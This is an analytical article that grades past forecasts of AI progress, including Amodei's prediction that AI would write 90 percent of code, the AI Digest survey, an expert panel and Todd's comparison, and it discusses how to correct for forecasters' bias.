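| Reading | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|
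| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | About 50% | No |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% | Unclear |
| All code, industry-wide | About 40% | No |
| Code that reaches production, industry-wide | 20–25% | No |

None of these shares is a published count. The industry figures are especially unreliable because they come from a chatbot's summary of surveys, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of two or more for the prediction to have come true.

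Redwood Research considers the first reading charitable, because it limits the claim to Anthropic, but still concludes that the prediction failed. It also estimates how much the failure should count against Amodei. If "three to six months" means he thought 4.5 months was the most likely wait, he gave success within six months roughly a 65 percent chance and failure 35 percent. A sceptic who had given failure an 80 percent chance would have assigned the actual outcome 2.3 times as much probability, which is a real but small advantage to get from a single question.

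### What happened next

*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. By June he had gone eight months without writing a line by hand, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That would mean he stopped in October 2025, about a month after Amodei's deadline.

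Cherny builds the tool he was using, so he was probably among the first to stop. Redwood Research had expected Anthropic as a whole to reach 90 percent of merged code 9 to 15 months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. The engineers' accounts fit that range. If the prediction was about Anthropic, Amodei was very probably right about the 90 percent figure and wrong about the date by a few months to a year. If it was about the whole industry, we may never know for sure whether he was right, because most companies keep their code private.

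Amodei's standard is looser. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the decade, but almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months would fall within it.

### The prediction as a question

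Resolution criteria would have prevented most of this argument. A version that an outsider could settle might read:

*Will AI write at least 90 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merges between 11 August and 10 September 2025? Count every line added to code that staff share or that the company deploys. Leave out training data and copied libraries. A line counts as AI's if no person edited it before the merge. Exactly 90 percent counts as yes. The source is a figure that Anthropic publishes, with its method, by 31 December 2025. If Anthropic publishes none, three outside engineers with access to the code decide. If they get no access, the question is void.*

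The forecaster then attaches a probability, which Amodei didn't do for this claim. (In the same talk he did give "maybe 70 or 80 percent" for AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within two to four years, but without a test for recognizing it.)

Even if AI clearly wrote 90 percent of a company's code, we would learn little from that about productivity. Amodei said AI had made teams roughly ten times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at such a company would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

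Forecasting sites routinely write criteria like these, but they can still choose answer ranges that are too wide to be informative. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* concerns a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It specifies a date, a source and a rule for results that fall exactly on a boundary. Its top answer was "30% - 100%", which traders gave an 89 percent probability. That answer was correct, but it didn't show whether traders expected a score of 35 percent or 95 percent.

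### The AI Digest survey

The source Manifold named was a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the end of 2024, its 421 participants forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group took fast progress seriously.

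| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
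| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast generally did well on benchmarks, but it was too low on Cybench. Some participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they might alarm regulators. Participants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting nearly twice the gain that occurred.

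The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast from before the announcement was out of date by the end of 2024. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median from after the announcement about 10 points above it. The combined median of 40 percent almost matched the outcome because it mixed forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7 percent, well above the outcome.

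The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in one year, which few people had expected.

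Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those medians is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering "50 percent", but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

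Other questions took some improvisation to resolve. The FrontierMath baseline came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored at most 18.7 percent. The RE-Bench result covered five of the seven tasks. The makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period. Qualitative forecasts are even harder to score. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she describes deciding that this prediction had clearly failed, then finding the case more ambiguous when she came to score it.

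Some participants added ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. About 77 percent of the 906 ranges did, close to the 80 percent expected from well-calibrated forecasts, but the share varied by question from 58 percent for revenue to 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. Because everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers, this is closer to seven tests of calibration than to 906, and one more surprise like revenue would have made the whole group look overconfident.

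### The expert panel so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but a few already have answers.

The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI to reach 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming, the panel's median forecast for 2026 was 14 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the best score was already 33 percent.

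Experts also gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the experts had spread their 60 percent evenly over the years, each year would get about 4 percent, so a solution this early would be a surprise. It wouldn't show that 60 percent was a bad estimate for 2040, since a forecaster who says 60 percent already thinks the event is more likely than not.

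The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success shows how the underestimates can arise. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is the rate in METR's first paper, although METR had published a much faster rate in January.

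One apparent underestimate may be due to the data forecasters were given rather than to poor judgement. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. But the institute had shown them a starting value of 2 percent, which the researchers who produced it later revised to about 4.1 percent. If the 5.7 percent comes from the same series, the forecasters overestimated growth, because they expected AI's share to double and it rose by only about 40 percent.

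### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and by his account only a little. Someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

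He included himself. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40 percent a year earlier. He had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Researchers' forecasts were even further off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, from December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind.

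Todd is open about his misses, but the way he chose and scored the forecasts favours his conclusion in several ways:

- He scored forecasts for December in October. Benchmark records can only rise and revenue mostly does, so a forecast that is too low can fail early, while one that is too high can't fail until the year is over. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high, but it isn't a miss yet.
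- Most of his examples are benchmarks and revenue, which grew quickly. He mentions that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth, but this hardly enters the verdict.
- He mainly compares medians with outcomes and gives no common score, such as a Brier score, across groups. A forecaster whose wide range included the result gets little credit for it.
- The panelists answered fixed questions, whereas company leaders' forecasts come from talks and interviews, so the result depends on which remarks one picks.

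The last of these matters most for the claim about company leaders. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes Musk's guess from April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 Musk gave the end of 2027 as the date for AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level. Todd's rule allows up to three times the stated period, which would extend the first forecast from 20 months to 60, so nobody could judge it wrong until 2029.

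AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. In September 2026 it counted five as settled. Four of those, including Amodei's 90 percent, had missed because they expected too much too soon. This sample suggests that forecasts about AI are hype, while Todd's suggests that they are too timid. Each is right about its own sample. Predictions attract attention partly because they are bold, so a collection of the loudest will tend to favor those that expect too much.

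Still, these problems don't overturn Todd's main finding. AI passed the FrontierMath score that experts had forecast for 2030 four years early, and that forecast wouldn't count as too fast under any scoring method.

### Correcting for a known bias

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, so a reader has fairly good reason to move their benchmark dates earlier. The panel's forecasts were too low in 2025 and looked too low again in spring 2026, after its members had had time to learn from the first results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated benchmark progress. Todd's rule makes a similar correction to company leaders' forecasts, but moves their dates later. The AI Futures Project has also used its grade for *AI 2027* to recalculate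 that scenario's dates.

There is much less evidence here than the number of misses suggests. One generation of models can beat the forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of ρ with one another, together they are as informative about the group's bias as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, that comes to 10/7.3, or 1.4. Ten misses in the same direction would then be only slightly more informative than one.

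Biases also change. The AI Digest participants went from far too low on FrontierMath to somewhat too high after a single announcement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked forecasts that researchers made in 2016 and found no consistent bias, with dates too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, looked at older Metaculus forecasts about AI and warned that most had come due before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, a period that felt very different from what followed. Todd says his own forecasts improved after the end of 2025 because he had understood his mistakes, so a reader who moved his newer forecasts earlier would be correcting the same error twice. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a new edition of the AI Digest survey, which should show whether participants have adjusted their revenue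 forecasts.

Correcting a forecast for past errors is riskiest when the correction comes from a different kind of question. The median expert expected AI to take a little over five years to reach 75 percent on FrontierMath, and it took about one. Dividing the panel's forecast time to AGI by the same factor of five would move the date from 2050 to about 2031. But a mathematics benchmark has clear answers that a program can check, whereas AGI on the panel's definition covers nearly all non-physical work. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so benchmark results haven't yet shown which group's timeline is more credible.

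When someone has found the cause of an error, correcting that cause is safer. The experts' forecast for the time horizon matches a doubling time of seven months. Using the 131-day doubling time that METR had reported in January raises the forecast for the end of 2026 from 3.4 hours to 5.8 hours. METR's November update suggests that even 5.8 hours is too low.
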